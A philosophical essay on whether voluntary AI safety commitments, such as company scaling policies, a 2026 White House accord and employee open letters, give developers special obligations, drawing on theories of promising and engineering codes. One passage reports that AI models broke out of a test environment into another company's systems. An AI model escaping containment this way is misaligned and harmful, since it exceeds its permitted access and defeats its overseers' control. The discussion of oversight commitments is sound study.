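# Do Voluntary Safety Commitments Give AI Developers Special Professional Obligations?

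## What AI developers have promised, and what a special obligation would be

Companies that build advanced AI systems have published safety promises that no law required. Some of their employees have signed statements, taken jobs in safety teams or joined societies with a code of ethics. A special obligation is a duty that a person has because of something they did, a relationship they are in or a position they hold. The question is whether any of these promises or other voluntary acts creates one. Suppose a company publicly promises to hold back any model whose dangers it cannot control, and a researcher takes a job there because of that promise. The company later drops the promise, and her manager tells her to carry on with her work. Does she owe anyone more than any other employee does?

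In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI, moved that year to Anthropic, which he considered the more cautious of the two. In September he resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His public complaint was about a race toward self-improving systems rather than a broken pledge. One can admire his resignation without thinking that the colleagues who stayed did wrong. Whether they did depends partly on what they had undertaken, and the word "commitment" is used for at least four things: company commitments, personal pledges, safety roles and codes of ethics.

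### Company commitments

A company commitment is a public safety undertaking that someone makes in a firm's name. The American pattern began with the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of July 2023, eight undertakings that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, initially accepted. The companies agreed to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous abilities, which is known as red-teaming. They also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining undertakings were to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and video, publish reports on significant new models, research social harms, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

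The commitments are narrower than the list suggests, because those that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than the company's best at the time. The wording on duration is weaker still. Companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and stating an intention is not yet making a promise. Even so, it is far from clear that the end point has arrived. The United States has no federal law regulating AI models, as The Straits Times noted, while European and Californian rules now cover some of the same ground. The text doesn't specify whose regulations would count, and it contains no penalty for breach.

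The present counterpart is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Elon Musk (xAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). It concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Going by the passages in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company undertakes to

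1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
4. designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

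Nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. A company that breaks the agreement might still face legal consequences, since the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers with their public claims.

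The lack of legal force matters less to the moral question than vagueness does, since people keep and break promises every day that no court would consider. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects that companies may define safety for themselves and face no consequences for breach, and the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky notes that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. If nobody can tell what would count as breaking a promise, it is hard to tell what the promise requires. The accord is firmer than its 2023 predecessor in one respect, though. Its signatories declare their companies committed whether or not the law comes to require these steps, while the 2023 companies stated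 an intention with an end point.

A promisee is the person to whom a promise is made and who can demand that it be kept. The accord mentions customers and the public as people whose confidence the controls should win, and the President signed it too. It mentions employees only as the staff who will run and check the controls. If the researcher in the opening case worked for a signatory, she would help carry out the company's promise, but that would not make her a promisee. The accord also doesn't commit the companies to slow or stop anything, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out at once.

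Other company commitments do reach that far. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI had pledged to pause development if risk reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, until it could build better controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote, and the company was itself the judge of whether its pledge applied.

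Some commitments are informal. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed Amodei's promise of independent evaluators with employee-like access and wrote "we will do the same" in a social media post quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The accord that Brockman signed for OpenAI two weeks later requires an external evaluator but does not specify how much access the evaluator gets. Companies made a much more formal commitment at the White House in August, when they accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the framework's text stayed private. The government may hold the companies to it, but the public cannot know when they have broken it.

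### Personal pledges and "Pacing the Frontier"

A personal pledge is a commitment an individual makes in their own name about what they will or will not do. In 2018, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, collected signatures from researchers who pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. They made the pledge publicly, but not to anyone in particular. A signer who later joined a weapons project would lose some reputation but face no formal sanction.

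Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Though larger in scale, the statement is not a pledge of the same kind. One early copy carries 1,171 names, and a day after publication Nolan put the total above 1,200. The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Some of them, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, have real power over the pace of their companies' work.

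The signatories first warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They then explain that nobody slows down alone because each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to. Finally, they request that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. "Request" is the only verb in the statement that has the signatories as its subject. Granting the request would not itself slow development, because somebody would still have to decide to use the tools once they were built. The signatories don't promise to do anything, whether or not the government agrees.

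This looks deliberate. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi praised the letter for separating groundwork from a call to intervene now, which let people sign even if they doubted that the time to intervene had come. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some signatories added comments in a personal capacity, and a few of these express stronger opinions than the letter does. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the race to slow and writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but neither he nor Schulman says what he will do.

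So the statement is weak evidence that anyone has made a personal pledge, but better evidence of what people in the industry know. More than a thousand of them have put on record that they see a serious danger in their industry's work, and they cannot later plead ignorance of it. That knowledge may matter a good deal to what they owe, but it would matter in the same way if they had recorded it only in private.

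A true pledge of conduct would look more like the one proposed in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Signers would make a conditional pledge to stop work, which would take effect only once a stated number of others had made it. Stopping could mean taking unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but refusing to do anything except safety projects. A website would keep the names confidential until the condition was met. According to the proposal, even a pledge that had not taken effect would give the public more information than an open letter, because it would show that signers were ready to make a personal sacrifice. That seems right, but the proposal is not evidence that anyone has taken such a pledge.

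### Safety roles and codes of ethics

The list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* does show that some jobs have the stated purpose of finding, measuring or reducing the dangers of a company's AI systems. Summer Yue signed as Director of Alignment and Risk at Meta, and Micah Carroll works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI. Someone who takes such a job promises the employer to do that work, and the employer can redefine the job, move her to another or dismiss her for doing it badly. The people outside the company whom the work should protect are not party to the contract, and they have nobody to complain to about a careless evaluator. Whether she still owes them something is disputed. The accord makes this question more pressing, because a company that keeps the second undertaking must give somebody the job of checking the controls, and the reliability of its promise to the public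 then depends on how well that person does the job.

Codes of ethics bind people, if at all, through membership. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society, has a code that makes the public good the primary consideration. Members take on the code as individuals, and the ACM can discipline or expel them for violating it. But a programmer who is expelled can keep doing the same job, and many AI researchers never joined.

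Unlike doctors, AI developers do not need a state licence that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Attempts to license software engineers have not changed this, so a developer who ignores every code and pledge can still lawfully keep building AI.

One person can stand in several of these relations at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Anca Dragan is vice-president for AI safety and alignment at Google, she signed "Pacing the Frontier", and her company's chief executive signed the accord. The role is hers, but the accord is Google's and the statement contains no promise, so she has not made three separate promises to keep AI safe.

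### What a special obligation would add

Everyone has a general duty not to expose others to serious unjustified risk, whatever they have promised and whoever employs them. If a researcher's next task would do that, she has a reason to refuse it, and so does a contractor who never read the company's safety policy. A special obligation depends on a particular pledge, post or membership, and ends if that is taken away. One way to test whether a pledge creates such an obligation is to imagine that the researcher and the contractor do the same work with the same knowledge and the same power to affect the outcome, but only the researcher has signed a pledge. If continuing would be equally wrong for both, the general duty fully explains why it is wrong, and the pledge adds nothing.

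The opening case poses a further difficulty because the company made the promise, while the researcher relied on it. The company may well have wronged her, but a claim against her employer does not by itself give her an obligation to the public. An argument that she has such an obligation must explain how it arises.

A permission to stop work also differs from a duty to stop. An employee with permission does nothing wrong by stopping, but she does wrong by carrying on only if she has a duty to stop. Arguments for one can easily be mistaken for arguments for the other. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, claims that companies struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside can enforce them, and that organised staff could. Some staff had already begun to organise. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes a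 Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that wants stronger safeguards, and employees who were urging top executives to pause. If the claim about enforcement is correct, staff have a good reason to organise, but it does not follow that a colleague who stays out of it has failed in a duty to anyone.

### Four positions

One position is that safety commitments are promises, so those who make them owe it to the people they promised to keep them. Another is that a code of ethics can make AI developers a profession, whose members owe what the code demands. This position uses the philosopher Michael Davis's definition of a profession as people in one occupation who voluntarily organise to serve a moral ideal beyond what law, market and ordinary morality require. A third position is that the duty comes with the job, so anyone in a safety role owes it to the people that role protects, whether or not they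 signed a pledge. The opposing view is that AI developers have no special obligations of this kind, only the general duties that everyone has, which may weigh more heavily on people who know more and can do more.

These positions differ on what grounds the duty and how much it requires. The ground could be a promise, a shared code, a job, or only the danger itself. The duty might require a researcher to stop work, or she might have done all she owes once she has raised her objection and refused to sign a false report.

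## The view that commitments bind as promises

Promising is the most familiar way to take on a new duty. A woman who would otherwise be free to stay in bed on Saturday has to help her neighbour move house if she promised to, even when plenty of other people could carry the boxes. If safety commitments are promises, they could give AI developers new duties in the same way. A developer that promised to stop training a model at a certain point would have to stop on reaching it, even if nobody had proved that the model was dangerous.

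There is a good case that voluntary safety commitments are promises. The companies chose the word "commit", and they used it in front of people who had good reason to want assurance. Outsiders cannot inspect a powerful model beforehand, and they would bear much of the harm if it went wrong. The companies also gained trust and recruits by making the commitments. Someone who gains by telling others what they can count on cannot easily claim afterwards that she was only describing her plans. Whether this case holds up depends on what makes a promise binding, which philosophers disagree about.

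### Why promises bind

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), traces the duty to keep a promise to the assurance the promise gives. Suppose Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something, knowing that he wants to be sure of it and meaning to make him sure, and each of them knows all this about the other. Then Ann must do it unless Ben releases her or she has some special justification. Scanlon also recognises weaker duties. Someone who has led others to expect something, even carelessly, must take reasonable steps to keep them from losing by it, and a timely warning may be enough. But if Ann has promised to drive Ben to the airport on Friday, warning him on Thursday that she won't come does not release her from the promise.

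John Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that promising is a social practice with rules, rather like a game. Anyone who freely and knowingly says "I promise" must do what she said, unless the rules excuse her. The practice is useful only because most people follow the rules, so someone who uses it to win trust and then ignores them takes unfair advantage of everyone else. On his account, the practice must be just and the person must use it voluntarily, but no particular listener has to have formed an expectation. Critics object that if Ann breaks a promise to Ben and leaves him stranded, she wrongs Ben, not promise-keepers in general.

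Joseph Raz, in "Promises and Obligations" (1977), and David Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), treat promising as a power to give someone else a right over what one will do, much as an owner can give away a bicycle by saying so. A person uses this power by communicating an intention to bind herself by that very act. Raz thinks the power is valuable because it lets people create special ties with one another. Owens thinks people have an interest in holding authority over what others do, apart from wanting to know what they will do. On both views, someone must receive the right, and that person can normally decline it and can later give it up. The recipient need not believe that the promise will be kept.

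### Four kinds of commitment

These accounts suggest four things to look for in a safety commitment: an intention to be bound, a promisee, acceptance by that promisee, and someone with the power to release the developer from it. Scanlon's and Rawls's accounts do not require formal acceptance, but ordinary promises usually have all four.

Many companies' published frameworks consist of if-then commitments. As Karnofsky (2024) explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model where necessary until they are. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must have no easy way to get that help from it. The condition concerns the model, rather than how many other people have signed, as in a conditional pledge. Karnofsky, who had helped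 to develop the idea, counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, though they were not equally firm. OpenAI ruled out further development of models whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards, while Google left itself a choice between pausing work and adding further protocols.

A framework written in firm language can show that a company intends to be bound, but the promisee is much harder to identify. Nobody accepts a document posted on a website as they would accept a promise, and the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it. Thomas Hobbes remarked in *Leviathan* that a man bound only to himself is not bound, since whoever can bind can also release. His point largely applies to a company that alone decides when its framework ends.

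A chief executive's public statement may have a more definite audience. When Sam Altman wrote "we will do the same" about independent evaluators, he was answering Dario Amodei, who could have accepted this as a promise from one company to another. But executives also say "we will" when they announce products, and a company that misses a launch date has not normally broken a promise. If Altman made a promise, he made it on OpenAI's behalf, so it would still bind the company under his successor. Amodei could waive any claim Anthropic had, but it is hard to see how he could waive one belonging to the public.

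An employee's signature on an open letter binds her only if the letter contains an undertaking, and "Pacing the Frontier" makes a request instead. The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons did contain an undertaking, but the signers made it to no one in particular. The most plausible recipients of the promise are the other signers. If each signed partly because the rest were signing, and everyone knew this, then each gave the others some assurance, though a weak one among hundreds of strangers.

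Suppose two evaluators at the same company agree that neither will approve a safety report if management cuts the tests short. Each means to be bound and knows to whom. Each accepts the other's promise by giving her own, and either can release the other by saying so. Both have something at stake, because a manager can easily sideline a lone objector and each is taking a risk she might not take alone. An ordinary conversation gives them the mutual knowledge Scanlon describes, which is hard to establish between a company and the world. They have also used the practice of promising that Rawls describes, and each has given the other the right that Raz and Owens describe. The two are therefore bound on any of these theories.

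The evaluators owe their promises to each other. Someone who promises a friend to visit his mother owes the visit to the friend, even though the mother is the one who benefits. If the evaluators agree to let the matter drop, neither has broken a promise, and the public is no better protected than it was before they promised. The clearest safety promises are therefore owed to people whose reasons for wanting them kept may be quite different from the public's.

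### Whether the public can be a promisee

A government can to some extent stand in for the public as the recipient of a promise. Without a stand-in, one could conclude that a promise to the public is impossible, because the public at large never accepts anything and a company that wanted to be released would not know whom to ask. The White House could accept the commitments that companies made to it in 2023, and it could presumably have released the companies from them. It didn't, and the commitments stayed in place even after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

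A second answer draws on Scanlon. If promises bind because they knowingly give people an assurance they want, the promisees could be the particular people who knew of a commitment, wanted it and arranged their lives around it, and need not include the whole public. This answer's weak point is that it requires their reliance to have been reasonable.

There is some evidence on whether companies have kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. They scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, using only material the companies themselves had published by the end of that year. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters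 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3%, ranging from 13.3% for Apple, which had signed about a year after the others, to 83.3% for OpenAI.

This does not mean that companies kept half of their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight undertakings required companies to publish anything. Companies can also have a decent reason for silence. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, but describing their defences in full would help thieves. (The paper gives the average on this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Other scores are too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, although they made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships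 with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also does not show that a company acted because of its promise.

The scores are better evidence of how little an outsider could check. When nobody can check an assurance, its value depends on how much one trusts the speaker. By their scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, deserved more trust than the other ten companies, averaging 74.4% against 40.7%. Later events give less reason for trust. The campaign site *Do not accept*, citing a July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, counts four companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause.

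If the public can't reasonably rely on these promises, Scanlon's account has the awkward result that a company with a bad enough record would assure nobody and so would not owe it to anyone to keep its promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed by Anthropic if he had ever put the faintest credence in its policy. On Scanlon's view, he has little to complain of because he expected so little. Raz and Owens avoid this result, since on their view a promise can bind even when the promisee thinks it worthless. But their view requires that the promisee received a right, which again raises the question of who the promisee was.

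### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test case for this view, because the company made an unusually explicit promise and later withdrew it. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. More capable models would need stricter safeguards. The company wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards for their level. It called the document a "public commitment" and said it would "evolve over time". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used the phrase "public commitment" in March 2025.

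Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a light revision from April, Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the April revision also clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which anyone can do without having promised anything.

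The company's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that government action had been slow, and that one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for higher levels alone.

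Karnofsky (2026) goes further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the pledge was harming safety work. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. Declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds would have triggered a ruinous pause with little public benefit, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but the pressure he describes is still a serious objection to rigid promises, because they give the promisor a motive to misjudge whether the condition has been met.

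The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, even if breaking them was right. He quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, who calls the old policy unworkable and thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon it and should be held accountable for doing so. These judgments are consistent, since someone who misses a wedding to take a stranger to hospital has acted well and still owes the couple an explanation. But thezvi concedes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. If so, even people who are sure there was a promise don't think it now gives anyone a sufficient reason to stop work.

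Anthropic had always reserved a right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, so whether the policy was a promise depends largely on how far that right extended. A builder who may change the materials has still promised a house, but he has promised very little if he may also decide not to build. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post published while the old version was in force, argued that the policy never strictly required a pause. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says people expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the complete removal of the if-then structure. Karnofsky replies that he had always expected drastic revisions to such a new kind of policy.

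The wording of 2023 supports the critic, I think it fair to say, more than it supports Karnofsky.

Anthropic said its future updates would define higher levels and make "course corrections" to existing ones, which is a strange way to describe dropping the duty to pause. Some employees also went beyond the text. Habryka reports that they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas concedes that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 suggested a much more ironclad commitment than the company now accepts, and he counts himself among those who acted poorly.

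If Anthropic made a promise, someone other than Anthropic had to be able to release it from that promise. The board approved the new version, but the board is part of the company. The British government is a more plausible promisee. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed that government's support for such policies and singled out the pause as perhaps the most notable part of its own. But it also described the policy as one it was adopting "unilaterally", which makes the document look more like a report to the government than a promise to it.

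The LessWrong critic says that many people made career decisions because of the pledge, and Thomas agrees that it played some role in recruiting safety-minded staff. Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in this but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Anyone who did rely on the pledge could release Anthropic from what it owed them, but not from what it owed others. A recruit who read the drafts of version 3.0 and raised no objection may have released Anthropic in this way, though silence about an employer's plans is weak evidence of consent.

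Anthropic might instead argue that it needed no release because circumstances had changed. A promise to meet for lunch lapses without a release if the promisor's child falls ill. But this argument works best for events the parties did not foresee, and they expected competition from the start. METR, the evaluation group that developed such policies with Karnofsky, had suggested an escape clause for it. The second version of Anthropic's policy contained one, quoted by thezvi, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The company did not use that clause. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Discovering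 that a promise was a bad one is a reason to ask for release, but it does not make the promise lapse.

The timing counts in Anthropic's favour. Two weeks before the change, the company had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, although it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that the model did. By its own assessment, then, it gave notice before any pause was due. That may satisfy Scanlon's weaker duty to warn people who could lose out because of a false expectation, although the warning came too late for anyone who had already turned down another job.

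### Whether a company's promise binds its staff

Both sides of this dispute use the image of Ulysses tied to the mast. A board member, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the story, Ulysses stayed tied because his crew had orders to ignore him when he begged to be released. An AI company's staff are the obvious counterpart to the crew, so it matters whether they have similar orders to refuse when the company's leaders want to abandon a commitment.

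On the face of it, a company's promise does not bind its employees. When a bank promises a customer a fixed rate of interest, the cashier has promised nothing. Writing the promise doesn't bind an employee either, since a lawyer who drafts a lease doesn't owe the rent. But an employee who tells a worried outsider that he can hold the company to its word gives an assurance of her own. She can't make the company pause, so she can't sensibly have promised that it would. She may still be obliged to tell him once she learns that he is mistaken, and perhaps to resist the company's change of policy. The philosopher Robert Long, in a comment that thezvi quotes, says that calling the policy a commitment carries an obligation to fight its removal or to own up to breaking it. This seems right, but only for the few people who gave such assurances.

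An employee considered simply as the company's agent carries out its undertakings without becoming a party to them. While the pause pledge was in force, an Anthropic researcher had good reason to refuse an order that violated it, because the order went against the company's own policy. Anthropic also has a procedure for staff to report breaches of the policy. Once the company changes the policy, however, her duty as its agent changes too, so that duty gives her no reason to hold the company to its original pledge.

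Margaret Gilbert develops her theory of joint commitment in *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006) and other works, starting from small cases such as two people out for a walk together. In her account, once each has openly shown that she is ready to walk with the other, and both know it, they are committed as a pair. Neither may simply wander off, and each has standing to rebuke the other if she does. A safety team whose members had told one another "if the safeguards aren't ready, we stop" could be jointly committed in this way, and management could not cancel that commitment by editing a document.

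It is much less plausible that a whole company's workforce is jointly committed to its published policy. Taking a job under the policy does not show that an employee is ready to uphold it against the employer. If employees have jointly accepted anything, it is probably that the leadership decides on the company's behalf, in which case the leadership can also change the policy on their behalf. Even if they were jointly committed, they would answer to one another, and outsiders would have no claim on them, as with the two evaluators.

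The remaining possibility is that staff do wrong by helping the company break its word, even though they never gave their own. Someone who knowingly helps a debtor hide his money wrongs the creditor without owing the creditor anything. This explains why an engineer who trains a model the company promised not to train is in a worse moral position than the person who runs the canteen. But the argument applies only if the company's breach is wrong. If Anthropic was justified in dropping the pledge, as several of its critics allow, then an engineer who later trains a model that the old policy would have held back is not helping the company wrongly break a promise, though the company may still owe people an explanation.

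Complicity also doesn't explain why people who made commitments would owe more than people who did not. If the company is wrongfully breaking a promise, the researcher and the outside contractor, who do the same work with the same knowledge, are both helping it do so. Both therefore have a reason to refuse that they would not have had if the company had promised nothing. The researcher owes more than the contractor only if she has taken on an obligation herself, for instance by promising a colleague that she would refuse or by persuading a recruit to count on the pause.

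## The view that a code of ethics makes AI developers a profession

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, has a theory of professional ethics on which AI developers might have to refuse unsafe work, even though most have never promised anyone they would. He holds that a person takes on a profession's duties by claiming to be a member and earning her living that way, whether or not she has signed its code. On this view, the professional duties of AI developers depend on whether they belong to a profession, and if so, which one.

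### Davis's definition

Davis (2002) argues in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?* that members of a profession must share an occupation, organise voluntarily and have standards above those of law, market and ordinary morality. They must also earn their living "by openly serving a moral ideal", and do so in a morally permissible way.

Each element of the definition excludes something. One person cannot be a profession, and neither can a mixed group of doctors and lawyers, who share no occupation. Members must serve their ideal openly, so a physician has to let people know she is a physician before anyone can hire her as one. The ideal must be something every rational person would recognise as good, such as curing the sick or helping people obtain justice within the law. Thieves and torturers cannot form a profession because there is no morally permissible way to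 do what they do. If the members' standards demand no more than law, market and morality already do, the members have an honest occupation but not a profession.

Davis's definition of a profession is less exclusive than it sounds. He accepts the American Chemical Society's stated ideal, "the improvement of the qualifications and usefulness of chemists". His definition leaves out high pay, prestige and long training, which sociologists often treat as the marks of a profession, and for the most part it leaves out licences too. But he considers a code of ethics central, and says that in the United States an occupation usually shows it has organised itself as a profession by publishing one.

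### Robert Lund and the Challenger launch

Davis's main case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which he and Heinz Luegenbiehl describe in a teaching module, *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992). Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with O-rings. The rings had tended to erode on earlier flights, most of all on the coldest one. The launch site would be close to freezing on the morning of 28 January 1986, and hardly anyone had tested the rings below 40°F (about 4°C). The night before, Lund's engineers unanimously recommended against launching, and he agreed.

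The Space Center wanted to launch but would not do so without Thiokol's approval. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, reviewed the evidence again and decided that the rings should hold. Another vice-president was ready to sign if Lund approved. Lund repeated his objections. According to Davis's account, reprinted in the textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, Mason then apparently told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind. An O-ring failed during lift-off, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people aboard.

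Lund did not need a code to know that it is wrong to risk lives carelessly. But ordinary morality lets people give some extra weight to their own interests and those of people close to them. A parent may drive a child to school, for example, although one more car on the road slightly raises the chance of a fatal accident. Lund's job and his company's future were at stake, and a decent person might have thought they counted for something. The main American engineering code requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount", which means they may not trade it against such interests.

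A code also gives an engineer's objection more force. Without a shared standard on safety, an engineer who refused a dangerous task could only say that she personally disliked it, and her employer could treat her qualms as a defect and find someone without them. If engineers generally put safety first, her replacement would probably refuse too. Luegenbiehl and Davis therefore call a code a "contract between professionals". It protects each member from the pressure to cut corners by making it likely that the others will not take advantage of her good conduct. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* reports that a young programmer made much the same point about the ACM's revised code: "Now I know what to tell my boss".

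It is less certain that the codes of 1986 settled what Lund should do. The astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, so they were arguably not "the public". Luegenbiehl and Davis reject reading "the public" as everyone more or less equally, because few dangers strike everyone. They also reject reading it as anyone at all, because that would rule out building aeroplanes. They look instead for some relevant feature of the people at risk. One natural candidate is that those people cannot judge the danger for themselves. This would cover astronauts who did not know about the O-rings, and nearly everyone whom an advanced AI system might harm.

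### Why the code would bind

Davis bases the duty on a principle about cheating. Engineers maintain a voluntary and morally permissible practice with special standards. Someone who calls herself an engineer gets work partly because employers expect her to meet those standards. If she kept that benefit while doing less than the standards require, she would be cheating. Other things being equal, cheating is wrong, so she has an obligation to do what the standards require.

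On this view, engineers are bound by the code even if they never promised to follow it. Luegenbiehl and Davis think Lund would have had the same obligation if he had refused to join any engineering society. They compare it to a contract implied in law, which rests on what it is fair to require of someone who has benefited from her own action. In *Engineering and ethics* (1998), his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis imagines an engineer who protests that he never promised to follow the code, and the profession answers, "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an ..."

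Robert Nozick attacked arguments of this general kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that if neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, a resident who has enjoyed listening from her window does not owe them a day of entertainment in return. Davis has a good reply in the case of engineers, because they seek the benefit by using the title, but that reply does not apply to someone who has never used the title.

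The argument also resembles Rawls's account of promising, and it has a similar difficulty explaining who is wronged. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, Lund let down the engineers who had built a practice that allowed them to say no. But the astronauts surely had a worse complaint. Davis can answer that ordinary morality explains their complaint, but then the profession mainly adds a duty to colleagues, like the duty of the two evaluators who promised each other not to approve a report. The professional duty is at least more durable, because two engineers, unlike the two evaluators, cannot release each other from a standard that thousands of others help to maintain.

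Luegenbiehl and Davis write that if engineers did not generally act as their code requires, it would be "a dead letter" and Lund would have no professional reason to follow it. They take his engineers' unanimous recommendation as evidence that the code described how engineers actually acted.

In his review of Davis's *Thinking Like an Engineer*, Byrne (2000) objects that Davis wrongly assumes that a professional has no moral duties beyond what her organisation demands. But Luegenbiehl and Davis say in the module that engineers are also persons with responsibilities beyond their profession. Byrne more plausibly complains that Davis spends as much effort showing that codes are ineffective as showing that no profession can exist without one.

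### What the ACM and IEEE codes require

The codes most likely to apply to AI developers are those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Both put the public first. IEEE members, for instance, undertake "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

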